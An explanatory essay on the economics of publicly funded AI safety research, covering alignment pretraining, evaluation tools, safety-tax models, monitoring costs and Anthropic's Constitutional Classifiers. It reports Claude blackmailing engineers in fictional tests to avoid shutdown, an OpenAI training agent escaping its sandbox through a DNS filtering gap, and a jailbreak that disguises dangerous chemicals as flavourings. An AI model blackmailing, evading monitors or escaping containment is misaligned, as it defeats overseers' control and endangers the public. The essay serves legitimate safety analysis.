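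Public bodies also sometimes hold back information about developers' models. When AISI published tests of five language models in May 2024, it identified them only by colours such as Red and Blue. Readers learned that simple tricks could get around the safeguards of all five models, but not which companies had made the models. Researchers could still use the results to see how common the problem was, but the results didn't help customers choose a chatbot.

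Researchers can avoid most of these restrictions by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine. Thinking Machines Lab's credits are for this kind of research. The best open models are not far behind closed ones. AISI found that two recent open models did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. A team can therefore publish all its methods and data and still study a fairly advanced system. It would then have to test whether the method also works on the newest models, which may require a developer's help.

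### Helping careless developers and rivals

Once a method is public, its funder can't choose who uses it. It is available to developers that take safety lightly and to companies in rival countries.

If the main worry is accidents, the purpose of the funding is to get safety methods to every developer. A careful developer might have found a similar method by itself, while a careless one is unlikely to pay for the research but might use a method that costs little to apply. Harm from AI also crosses borders. An AI agent built in California or China could break into a hospital's computers in Leeds, so patients there are safer if its developer has used a method that British taxpayers paid for.

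One objection to making results open to every developer is that taxpayers end up subsidising foreign companies that compete with domestic ones. This objection is especially hard for Britain to answer, because most of the likely users of the results are American.

Under ARIA's standard terms, recipients own their results, but ARIA collects a small royalty if they license the results to an organisation outside Britain, or if they are based abroad and sell products that use them. British government bodies also pay no more for the resulting products than any other customer. These terms may be a sensible way to recover some public money from a new battery or medical device, but they make less sense for a safety method, because the royalty would fall on most of the developers whose models the research is supposed to make safer. ARIA can change its terms for a particular programme, as it did when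 it required open licences in Safeguarded AI.

The objection is stronger when a safety method also makes AI more capable, as training from human feedback did. If a government paid for a similar discovery today, rivals abroad could use it to catch up, and developers at home might spend less time on testing in response. Funders could reduce this risk by favouring work such as monitoring, which does less to improve a model's abilities, but they won't always know in advance what a discovery will be good for.

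A funder can also limit whom its researchers work with. UKRI does not support new collaborative projects with Russia, and it requires universities to check their research partners for security risks. Yet its open-access policy lets a Russian company read and reuse published articles as freely as a British company can. The two rules can be reconciled because readers learn much less from a paper than partners learn from a joint project. Some of the skill needed to make a method work stays with the people who developed it.

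## What a developer needs in order to use a published method

A developer can read a paper for free and still spend months getting its method to work. Suppose the university team publishes its lie detector with all the code, and no patent or licence restricts its use. The detector reads signals inside one particular open-weight model. A developer that wants it for its own chatbot still has to find the same signals in a different and much larger network, collect examples of that chatbot lying, and decide what should happen when the detector goes off during a customer's conversation. A company whose staff have never worked on such problems may not even notice that the paper is useful.

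### Absorptive capacity

Companies do research partly so that they can use other people's research, as Cohen and Levinthal argued in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). A company's laboratory makes discoveries and also employs people who can understand what rivals, universities and government laboratories have found. In *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), they call this ability absorptive capacity and define it as recognising the value of new outside information, assimilating it and applying it commercially.

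A company's ability to use outside research, called its absorptive capacity, depends mainly on what its people already know. In one experiment that Cohen and Levinthal cite, students learned the programming language LISP much better if they already knew Pascal. Similarly, a researcher who has built one lie detector for AI models can probably tell which details matter in a new paper.

A company can't easily buy the ability to use a published method. New technical staff take a long time to become useful because much of what they need to know is specific to the company and isn't written down. Even if a developer hired the inventor of the lie detector, that person would still have to learn how the developer trains its models and which teams to persuade.

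A company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. Cohen and Levinthal call this lockout. Without some absorptive capacity, the ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, the company misses early signs of important developments and can't see that more capacity would be worth having. By the time it notices those developments, catching up costs more.

To test the theory, they combined data on research spending in 1,719 business units of American companies in the 1970s with a survey of research managers. They expected companies to need more research of their own to use knowledge from universities, which rarely work on any one company's problems, than to use knowledge from suppliers, which often do. The results mostly fit this. The importance of university knowledge was associated with the largest increase in a company's research spending, followed by knowledge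 from government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, although not every difference in this ranking was statistically reliable. These were manufacturers from half a century ago, so the result can't show how large the effect is in AI. But much publicly funded alignment research comes from universities, and university knowledge seems to require the most research by the companies that use it.

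Absorptive capacity adds a cost to the earlier illustration, in which a developer gained $b$ from a safety method and spent $c$ on applying it. Let $a$ be what the developer must spend to get the method working in its own models for the first time. It adopts a free method only if

$$b - c > a$$

If the method brings a gain of $40 million and has a recurring cost of $10 million, a developer whose safety team can adapt it for $5 million ends up $25 million ahead. A developer without such a team might need $35 million to adapt it, and would not use the method because it would lose $5 million. Each developer has to pay for its own adaptation, but a funder can reduce that cost, for example by paying researchers to release code that works on more than one model.

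Cohen and Levinthal adjusted for company size instead of studying its effect, so applying their theory to large and small AI developers is an inference. A large developer can spare people to read papers and chips to test what they find, and it spreads the cost over more customers. But absorptive capacity in one field doesn't carry over to another, so a company with thousands of engineers who make models faster may have nobody who can judge a paper on deception. A big safety team can also become so used to its own way of thinking that it dismisses outside ideas. A small developer has fewer specialists, but if it builds on an open-weight model with standard software, its set-up may resemble the academics', and it may have less to adapt.

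Free publication most helps developers that already do safety research. This complicates the case for public funding, because a funder worried about accidents most wants to reach developers that don't do any.

### The alignment pretraining study

*Alignment Pretraining* is a good example to follow from paper to product. It describes a low-cost technique of adding synthetic text to a model's first training material. Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge, published it in early 2026 with outside co-authors, one of them at AISI.

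Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Much of the writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes systems that deceive or rebel. The researchers suspected that a model told to act as an AI assistant would copy this behaviour. To test this, they compared versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained each version on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words, and varied only the text about AI.

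The researchers then gave each version 4,174 scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI is designing its own successor and can make it either follow the developers' specification or secretly share the AI's own values. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action before any further training.

| What the model read about AI | Scenarios based on articles | Scenarios based on textbooks |
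|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus about 1% synthetic documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus about 1% synthetic documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The researchers wrote synthetic documents only for the scenarios based on articles, so the drop from 40% to 6% on the other scenarios suggests that the model learned something more general than a set of answers.

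The benefit also persisted after post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. After identical post-training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the version trained on ordinary web text.

The researchers thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, which runs the publicly funded Isambard machines, and two other supporters for computing power. They name no cash grant. They also credit free software and data from groups such as EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, without which they would have had to build their own training system. This earlier open research let a small group do work that would otherwise have needed a much larger one.

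### From paper to product

A developer interested in this technique would first try to reproduce the result. Geodesic made this fairly easy by releasing its models, its test questions and about 11 billion tokens of synthetic text. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or about $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Repeating the experiment would be worthwhile because the researchers couldn't afford to train each version several times, so nobody knows how much the results vary by chance. A funder can pay for one published replication, including the repeated runs, which would save every developer from doing its own.

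The next step is a test on the developer's own model, which may be hundreds of times larger. Retraining such a model from scratch would be far too expensive for an experiment, but Geodesic found that it may not be necessary. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of pretraining left a misalignment rate of 15.2% after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the researchers added them throughout. A developer could therefore try the technique on a model it has already pretrained. A public funder could pay for a similar test on a large open-weight model, but the developer has to supply the staff and chips for a test on a confidential one.

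Fitting the technique into the rest of the training process is harder. In Geodesic's experiment, the model trained on good examples became slightly more misaligned after post-training. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between their documents, which dealt with deception and power-seeking, and the safety examples in post-training, which dealt mostly with toxic content and dangerous requests. A developer would have its own post-training data and stages the study left out, such as reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Only people who know the developer's training process well can find such conflicts.

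Small details can decide whether a method works, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They trained the company's model, Claude, on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. Before training on each answer, they had Claude rewrite it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The misalignment rate in later tests was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. A developer that copied the general idea but skipped the rewriting might have concluded that the method was weak.

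The developer also has to check for damage to other abilities. Alignment pretraining lowered the average score on seven standard tests by two to four percentage points, but some individual scores changed more. In the version given good examples throughout training, the score on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. That could partly be chance, and a developer would need more runs to find out. It would also need more tests, because customers pay for many kinds of work. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from xAI (now SpaceXAI), for example, reports on coding, legal work and circuit design. Outside funders can pay for public tests of this kind, but the developer must run them on its unreleased model and decide how much loss it will accept.

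Even a method that works needs updating as the product changes. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models relied on ordinary chat conversations, which had been enough when people mostly used Claude as a chatbot. Then Claude began to act as an agent, using software tools to do tasks by itself. In tests using fictional scenarios, it sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that this happened mainly because the safety training had not covered situations like these.

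A funder can pay someone to maintain shared code and tests, though a six-month grant is likely to end long before developers stop needing the code and tests. Each developer must keep its own version of a method up to date, and under DSIT's terms, British public money can't be used for that work on a commercial product.

### Whether results hold at frontier scale

Outside researchers usually work with models that are small, open-weight or both, because they can't afford to train a frontier model and rarely have access to the internals of one. With a fixed amount of computing power, they also have to choose between training a few capable models and many weak ones. Geodesic chose many weak ones so that it could compare several kinds of training data. Its models couldn't use tools or carry out long tasks, so the researchers had to test them with two-option questions. A frontier model that picks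 the honest answer to such a question might still deceive its user during a week-long programming task.

Direct evidence on how well safety methods transfer to larger models is scarce and mixed. Ji and colleagues found in 2025 that models given further training tend to revert towards what they learned in pretraining. *Positive Alignment* (2026) says this tendency is stronger in larger models, and therefore argues for building good values into pretraining. If this pattern continues, safety methods that developers apply only after pretraining will hold less well at frontier scale than in academic experiments, while methods like Geodesic's may hold better.

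But Geodesic tested only one model size, so it doesn't know how many documents a larger model would need. Suppose a frontier model is trained on 30 trillion tokens. If the documents must always make up 1% of the training data, the developer needs 300 billion tokens of them, more than half as much text as Geodesic's models were trained on in total. If the 500 million tokens that Geodesic used at the end of training are enough for a model of any size, the cost of producing them is trivial.

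A method can also look worse than it is when tested on a small model. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that putting a policy on harmful requests into the model's standing instructions greatly reduced harmful answers, because the model could reason about the policy. A researcher testing this on a model too weak to follow the instructions might have abandoned the method.

More worryingly, a method might work on models up to some level of ability and do harm beyond it. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggests that a model that understands its own situation well might come to distrust its creators because of the synthetic documents. The post describes this as speculative, but experiments on models of 6.9 billion parameters can't rule it out, because those models don't have the understanding that would cause the problem.

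The best evidence that Geodesic's idea transfers comes from Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model on synthetic documents about its constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Its rate of blackmail in the fictional tests fell from 65% to 19%, and the researchers expect more documents to lower it further. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model was not just memorising the right response to the test. In separate experiments, the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The result supports the general idea at commercial scale, but it does not show that Geodesic's recipe would work there, because the documents, the tests and the stage of training all differed from Geodesic's.

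### Whether Anthropic took the idea from outside

Kutasov and colleagues describe such documents as one of three parts of the process Anthropic uses to align Claude, along with high-quality example conversations and reinforcement learning. So a frontier developer reports using a method closely related to one tested with the help of publicly funded computing.

It is much less clear whether the outside research caused this. A LessWrong post, *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, celebrates Anthropic's work as the company finally taking up an approach that its author had recommended for years. The post traces the idea through academic papers from 2023 and 2025 to Geodesic's study. Some commenters objected to the title because Anthropic adds the documents after the main part of pretraining. One also doubted that the effect would survive reinforcement learning for helpfulness or capability, since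 the published test used only harmlessness training.

The timing suggests that Anthropic did not simply copy Geodesic. Kutasov and colleagues say that the methods in their paper helped improve Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards. Geodesic used Opus 4.5 to write its test questions, so that model was in use before Geodesic finished its study. Anthropic had also found in an earlier experiment that synthetic documents about reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) made models cheat more or less often, depending on what the documents described. Its researchers have since proposed a related method that teaches a model the reasons behind its specification before training it on examples.

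Anthropic may have done more because of Geodesic's paper, or the two groups may have developed the same public ideas separately. No developer is known to have used Geodesic's own documents or recipe in a product.

This is roughly what Cohen and Levinthal's theory would predict, since the developer that used the idea already had researchers working on it. It also means a funder will find it hard to tell whether its money made a difference, because the companies best able to use outside research are the most likely to have been working on something similar.

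### Inspect

The clearest case of developers using a publicly funded result is Inspect, software for testing AI models that AISI released in May 2024. Inspect gives a model a task, lets it use tools, scores what it does and keeps a record. A companion collection holds more than 200 ready-made tests.

xAI used Inspect to measure how well Grok 4 could hack. It ran the model on CyBench, a set of 40 security challenges, and reported that Grok 4 solved 43% of them without guidance. A year later, however, the model card for Grok 4.6 described most of xAI's own tests as running on Grok Build, the company's own software, and did not name Inspect.

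Anthropic uses Inspect less directly, through its tool Petri. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri builds on Inspect. In Petri, one AI model plays out scenarios with the model under test, and another scores the transcripts for deception and other bad behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

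Anthropic built Petri on a public tool but did not free ride, because AISI uses Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit whose founder created Inspect, so that people will trust it to be independent of any developer. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current version as a collaboration with AISI's red team, the staff who look for ways to make models misbehave.

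Inspect probably spread because people can use it without understanding everything that went into it. Cohen and Levinthal expected an innovation built into equipment to spread faster than one that requires expertise from its users, and software like Inspect is close to equipment. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, replaced its own testing software with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid duplicating others' work, according to *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, also built its testing platform on Inspect.

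Even so, free software didn't remove the cost of adaptation. AISI says a serious testing team also needs somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to manage its use of different companies' models, and enough computing power. Most teams build these systems from scratch. In June 2026, AISI published a guide to its own systems, including code where it could, so that others would have less to build. In the illustration's terms, AISI first gave away the discovery and then spent more public money to lower $a$.

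It is not known how much work Inspect saved xAI or Anthropic, or whether either company made a model safer because of it. A developer can learn from a test that its model lies, but it still needs a method that makes the model more honest and a reason to use that method.

### Outside tests and a university training method

Developers also use individual tests that outsiders designed. For Grok 4, xAI used AgentHarm, which measures whether a model will carry out malicious tasks, and AgentDojo, which measures whether hidden instructions can hijack it. It also used MASK, whose 1,000 questions check whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Grok 4 carried out 14% of the malicious tasks, the hijacking attempts succeeded 2% of the time, and the model lied on 43% of the MASK questions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows that the company was still using AgentHarm and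 AgentDojo that April.

These model cards credit the researchers who designed a test but not their funders, so they don't show how much of the work had public or charitable funding. A funder that wants to know how developers use the research it funded would have to trace each test back to its original paper.

When xAI tested Grok 4.6, it changed the scoring of the MASK test because it had decided that the original scoring wrongly counted some obvious role-playing as lying. It reported a dishonesty rate of 1.9%. The correction may well be right, but nobody can compare that figure with Grok 4's 43%, and xAI chose the new rule for a test of its own model. A small grant for an independent group to maintain the test would help every developer and give the public a fairer comparison.

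Universities have also produced training methods that are easy to adopt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which researchers at Stanford University published in 2023, simplifies training from human feedback. In the usual version of RLHF, a developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then uses its scores to train the main model. DPO trains the main model directly on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same question, training reduces

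$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model gives to an answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability it gave before this stage of training. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The loss $L$ falls as the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the preferred answer rises relative to the same ratio for the rejected one.

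A developer that switches to DPO no longer has to train the second model, but it still needs the pairs of answers. Meta reported using the method for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The Allen Institute for AI used it for OLMo 3, and Geodesic copied that set-up for its own study, with 270,000 pairs. A small group could therefore apply a university's method with data and instructions that a non-profit had given away.

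DPO is a general way of training on preferences, so whether it makes a model safer depends on which answers the developer prefers. Only 26,000 of Geodesic's 270,000 preference pairs were about safety. It is also hard to tell how widely the most secretive developers use DPO. The Grok 4.6 card mentions supervised training and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", but this description is too general to show which published methods, if any, the developer used.

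## The safety costs that grants leave with developers

A developer that has paid to adapt the university's lie detector to its own chatbot still has to run the detector during every conversation, test each new model before release, secure the computers on which it trains the model, and wait until all this is done. The detector may also stop working on the next generation of models, and then somebody will have to do new research. A grant can pay for that research in full, but it can at most reduce the developer's other costs.

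### Research for each new generation

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike imagines AI systems doing much of future alignment research. These systems would carry their own alignment tax, because a trustworthy system may need more computing power than an untrustworthy one. How large a tax is acceptable depends on whether the research has to be repeated.

Leike first supposes that every new generation of AI, such as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, needs a fixed amount of alignment research. Without any tax, the computing power for this research might cost 1% as much as developing the new model. A tax of 1,000% makes the research eleven times as expensive:

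$$1\% \times (1 + 10) = 11\%$$

A product that cost eleven times as much as its rivals would fail, but the research is such a small part of the total cost that a developer could afford the increase.

If a new model cost $10 billion to develop, the safety research would cost $1.1 billion. Five developers working separately would spend $5.5 billion to learn much the same things. A funder could pay for the research once and publish the results. But $1.1 billion is about 60% of what Manifund expects all outside funders to give to AI safety in 2026, and the funder would need to raise the money again for the next generation of models.

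The calculation also assumes that the tax doesn't grow much from one generation to the next. Leike warns that otherwise it will compound. If the next generation of AI researchers cost eleven times as much again, the same alignment research would cost 1% × 11 × 11, or 121%, of what it costs to develop a model.

Alternatively, researchers might find one solution that works for every later generation. Let $X$ be the total cost of finding it, including the tax, and let $Y$ be the most that humanity could raise before it is too late. The project is affordable if

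$$Y > X$$

Suppose $Y$ is $100 billion and the research would cost $500 million without the tax. If the tax multiplied that cost by a hundred, $X$ would be $50 billion, which is still affordable. A lower tax would save money without changing the outcome. But if the research would cost $5 billion without the tax, the same multiplier would raise $X$ to $500 billion and make the solution unaffordable. Leike thinks a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable, depending on these numbers.

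Grants suit both kinds of research. Leike expects that if the research falls behind the models, developers would have to slow down or pause, which would be very hard to coordinate.

### Safety tax functions

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who writes about AI risk and strategy, draws both possibilities on one graph. The horizontal axis is how capable a technology has become, and the vertical axis is how much investment in safety it needs at that point. The curve is the technology's safety tax function.

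The cost of solving some safety problems levels off. Once builders had fire-resistant materials, they could use them in much larger buildings without inventing anything new. The cost of other problems keeps rising, as in computer security, where advances in computing keep giving attackers new ways in. Many problems fall in between, where somebody solves the main part but a smaller cost continues indefinitely.

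Cotton-Barratt suggests measuring both axes in the same units, such as dollars. If $C$ is everything spent so far on making AI more capable, and $S(C)$ is everything that must have been spent on safety by then, the safety tax is

$$t(C) = \frac{S(C)}{C}$$

A simple version of the in-between case has a fixed cost $F$ for research and a recurring cost equal to a share $k$ of the spending on capability. Then $S(C) = F + kC$, and the tax is

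$$t(C) = \frac{F}{C} + k$$

With made-up values of $10 billion for $F$ and 5% for $k$, the tax is 55% when the industry has spent $20 billion on capability. It falls to 15% at $100 billion and 6% at $1 trillion. The cost of the research adds less to the tax as the industry grows, but the tax never falls below 5%.

If funders paid all of $F$, developers would face a 5% tax from the start, so they would save a great deal early on but very little later. To reduce the 5%, a funder would have to support research that makes safety methods cheaper to use.

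The need for new research may also arise suddenly. If a problem appears only when models become too capable for people to check their work, the tax would jump at that point and fall afterwards. Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be highest when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent. A developer would then save the most by neglecting safety, just when its models could do a lot of harm. If funders had already paid for the necessary research, the peak would be lower.

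It is hard to say how much research would be enough. The answer depends on how much risk people might accept, since a smaller risk requires more investment. The required investment tends to vary little between levels of risk when engineers understand a technology well, but for AI it may vary widely. A budget that looks generous for one level of risk could be far too small for another.

### Training, testing and securing each model

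Even with good published research, each developer has to align its own models. Leike guessed that InstructGPT's total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's, and thought most of it did not depend on the size of the model. If the cost stayed fixed, it would be 0.5–2% of the cost of a model ten times as expensive as GPT-3.

Companies assign larger teams to align their more valuable models. The InstructGPT figures are rough guesses about models from 2020 and 2022, so they are not a guide to what alignment costs now. Shared code and data can reduce the cost for newcomers, but under British subsidy rules DSIT can't pay companies to align products they sell.

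OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) after its agents broke into Hugging Face. The company had expanded its monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and it estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

The monitoring works in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which cost more to run and which read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. A serious alert goes to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

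The 20% increase in computing applies only to the work that OpenAI monitors, which in August included all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If that work were a quarter of the company's computing, monitoring would add 5% to the total. OpenAI has not disclosed the actual share, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A spokesperson said that the company would not pass the cost on to customers because it arose from internal research. OpenAI's owners therefore bear it, at least for now.

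The cost of security is harder to estimate. OpenAI had to isolate programs that run code written by its models, cut risky work off from the internet and remove shared services that an attacker could exploit. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. A grant could pay for a secure design that any developer may copy, and AISI has already published a guide to its own testing systems. But each developer's engineers would still have to rebuild their own network and check that nothing has broken.

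Developers can share more of the cost of evaluation, because outsiders can write a test once for everyone and help to run it. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced in November 2026 that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from a secure environment on its premises. A grant could pay such assessors' salaries, which would also make them less dependent on the company they assess. The company would still have to provide access, computing power and staff to answer their questions.

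In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation compulsory before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. Public money could pay for research on what a good safety case contains. But a safety case for one developer's training run is little evidence that another's is safe, because the models, networks and monitoring systems differ.

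### Delay

Safety work takes time as well as money. Leike's figures, which are also dated, show how much time OpenAI saved by reusing data and code. Aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three months.

OpenAI's recent experience is a better example of what delay can involve. On 20 September 2026, the company was training an AI agent on a search task. The agent was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system, which translates website names into addresses. It used the gap to reach the internet and talk to a public chatbot.

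OpenAI stopped the training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*.

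OpenAI has not published the cost of the halt. capefearadvisors puts the company's 2025 costs at $34 billion, or about $1 billion every 11 days. Most of OpenAI's business carried on, so the halt wasted much less than that. But if it wasted even a twentieth, about $50 million, OpenAI lost more in 11 days than the Alignment Project's whole budget.

Falling behind could cost a developer even more. This was OpenAI's second halt in two months. In August it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that the two companies might therefore release models on different schedules while both were preparing to go public.

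A promise to pause development costs a company little until the company expects to have to keep it. Anthropic had committed to pausing if its models became too powerful for it to control. It withdrew that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

A research grant could not have restored the 11 days OpenAI lost to the halt, but earlier research might have shortened it, for example by producing a tested design for an offline training environment. OpenAI had to develop much of that design itself. It used its strongest models to attack the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes what they found, including ways to escape from supposedly secure virtual machines and to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.

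Because of research that OpenAI paid for, other developers can now look for the same weaknesses without first having an accident. But each company still has to search its own systems for these weaknesses, and may have to stop work if it finds any.

Some delay will also remain even when nothing goes wrong. OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Better tests could make these reviews faster, but a review must be able to delay a release to be useful.

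A developer minds a delay less if its rivals have to wait too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared standards that would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models passed each of a series of capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the proposal, reports that OpenAI described its own pause as having a competitive cost. Shared standards would reduce that cost, although they would not make the safety work any quicker.

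### Extra computation at each use

Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much extra computing power a safe model needs to do as well as an unsafe one. The developer might use that extra computing power, for example, to have the safe model write two answers and then keep the better one.

Suppose that a share $p$ of tasks needs $m$ times the usual computation, and that all tasks would otherwise cost the same. The extra cost is

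$$p \times (m - 1)$$

The formula subtracts one because the model would have had to answer once anyway.

| Safety measure | Share of tasks, $p$ | Multiple of usual cost, $m$ | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always write two answers and keep the better | 100% | 2 | 100% |
| Write four answers to some questions | 10% | 4 | 30% |
| Use a very expensive safeguard on rare, dangerous actions | 0.1% | 100 | 9.9% |

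Leike calculated the second figure, 40%, by multiplying four answers by 10% of tasks. That includes the one answer per task that an unsafe model would also have written, so the extra cost is 30%.

The developer can try to pass this cost on to its customers, but Leike thought that a tax of even 10% might be too high in a competitive market. A grant can't sensibly cover such a cost, since the bill would grow with every new customer and never end.

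Extra computation also can't repair every loss. Writing a refusal four times doesn't help the parent who asked about painkillers.

### Concentrating safety costs on dangerous tasks

The last row of the table suggests that developers in a competitive market could afford very expensive safeguards if they used them only on the most dangerous actions. Most of what an AI system does could cause little harm. If a developer can identify the one action in a thousand that might be catastrophic, it can spend a hundred times the usual amount on that action and raise its total costs by only about 10%.

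An AI agent that tidies up files on one person's laptop might need only ordinary checks. An agent about to change a large bank's customer database might first have to submit its plan to several other AI systems, including a slower model that engineers had tested more thoroughly. Companies already restrict their employees this way when they let only a few people make payments from the company's bank account and require everyone else to ask them.

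The saving depends on finding the dangerous actions accurately. Suppose that a detector catches all of the dangerous 0.1% but also raises false alarms on another 1% of actions. The expensive safeguard would then apply to 1.1% of actions, and the extra cost would be

$$1.1\% \times (100 - 1) \approx 109\%$$

The false alarms would more than double the developer's costs. A funder could therefore reduce a recurring cost by paying for research on better detectors, even if the safeguard itself stayed as expensive.

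Missed dangers are a worse problem because they never trigger the safeguard. The agent that escaped OpenAI's restrictions in September was doing a search task, which does not sound like one of the most dangerous things an AI system could do. Developers can rely less on detection if they design systems so that only a few closely watched agents can do serious damage. For example, an agent with no access to a bank's database can't corrupt it, however the detector classifies the agent's behaviour.

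### How Anthropic made its classifiers cheaper

Research can greatly reduce some recurring costs. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which block conversations that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, are one of the clearest examples. Their cost is a safety tax in the broad sense, because they protect against misuse by people rather than misalignment. But OpenAI's monitoring for misalignment also uses cheap detectors to decide when to run expensive ones, so similar savings may be possible there.

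Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, started with a constitution, a list of the kinds of content the system should allow or block. They had a language model generate many example conversations from this list and trained two classifiers on them. One classifier checked the user's request, and the other checked the model's answer as it was generated and could stop it partway through.

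The system refused more than 95% of attempts to get around the model's safeguards, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%, and refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers could exploit the separation between the two classifiers. For example, an attacker could ask the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. The answer would then look like a harmless discussion of flavourings to the classifier that checked it.

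The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier more than halved the rate at which testers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run. The researchers then made the system cheaper in two steps.

The first step was to put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier checks everything and passes on anything suspicious, about 10% of traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because the larger classifier makes the final decision, so a false alarm uses some computing power but doesn't usually lead to a refusal.

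Next, they replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe. To produce each token, a language model calculates many internal numbers that it would normally discard. The probe multiplies each of these by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the conversation looks. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

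The table compares the four systems. In it, a "serious weakness" means an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the testers' target questions.

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
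| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the last saving. Suppose running the large classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute. The small classifier takes about a third of a unit and passes 10% of traffic to the large one, for a total of about 0.43. The probe takes almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. The system with the probe therefore uses about an eighth as much compute, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

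The headline saving of 40 times is measured against the single classifier that reads both sides of the conversation, the most expensive of the four systems. The final system is about 29 times cheaper than the two separate classifiers. If the older system added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the new one should add about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives a figure of roughly 1%.

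Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. Much of this drop did not come from the new design, because the older design's refusal rate was only 0.073% of traffic in the later study. Refusals rose slightly when the researchers added the probe. The saving in computing power is more impressive than the drop in refusals.

A large developer that spent $1 billion a year on running its models would pay $237 million for the first system and about $10 million for the new one. A saving of that size can decide whether a company uses a safety method at all. In the example with five developers, none would use a method that cost $50 million to apply, but all of them would use one that cost less than $40 million.

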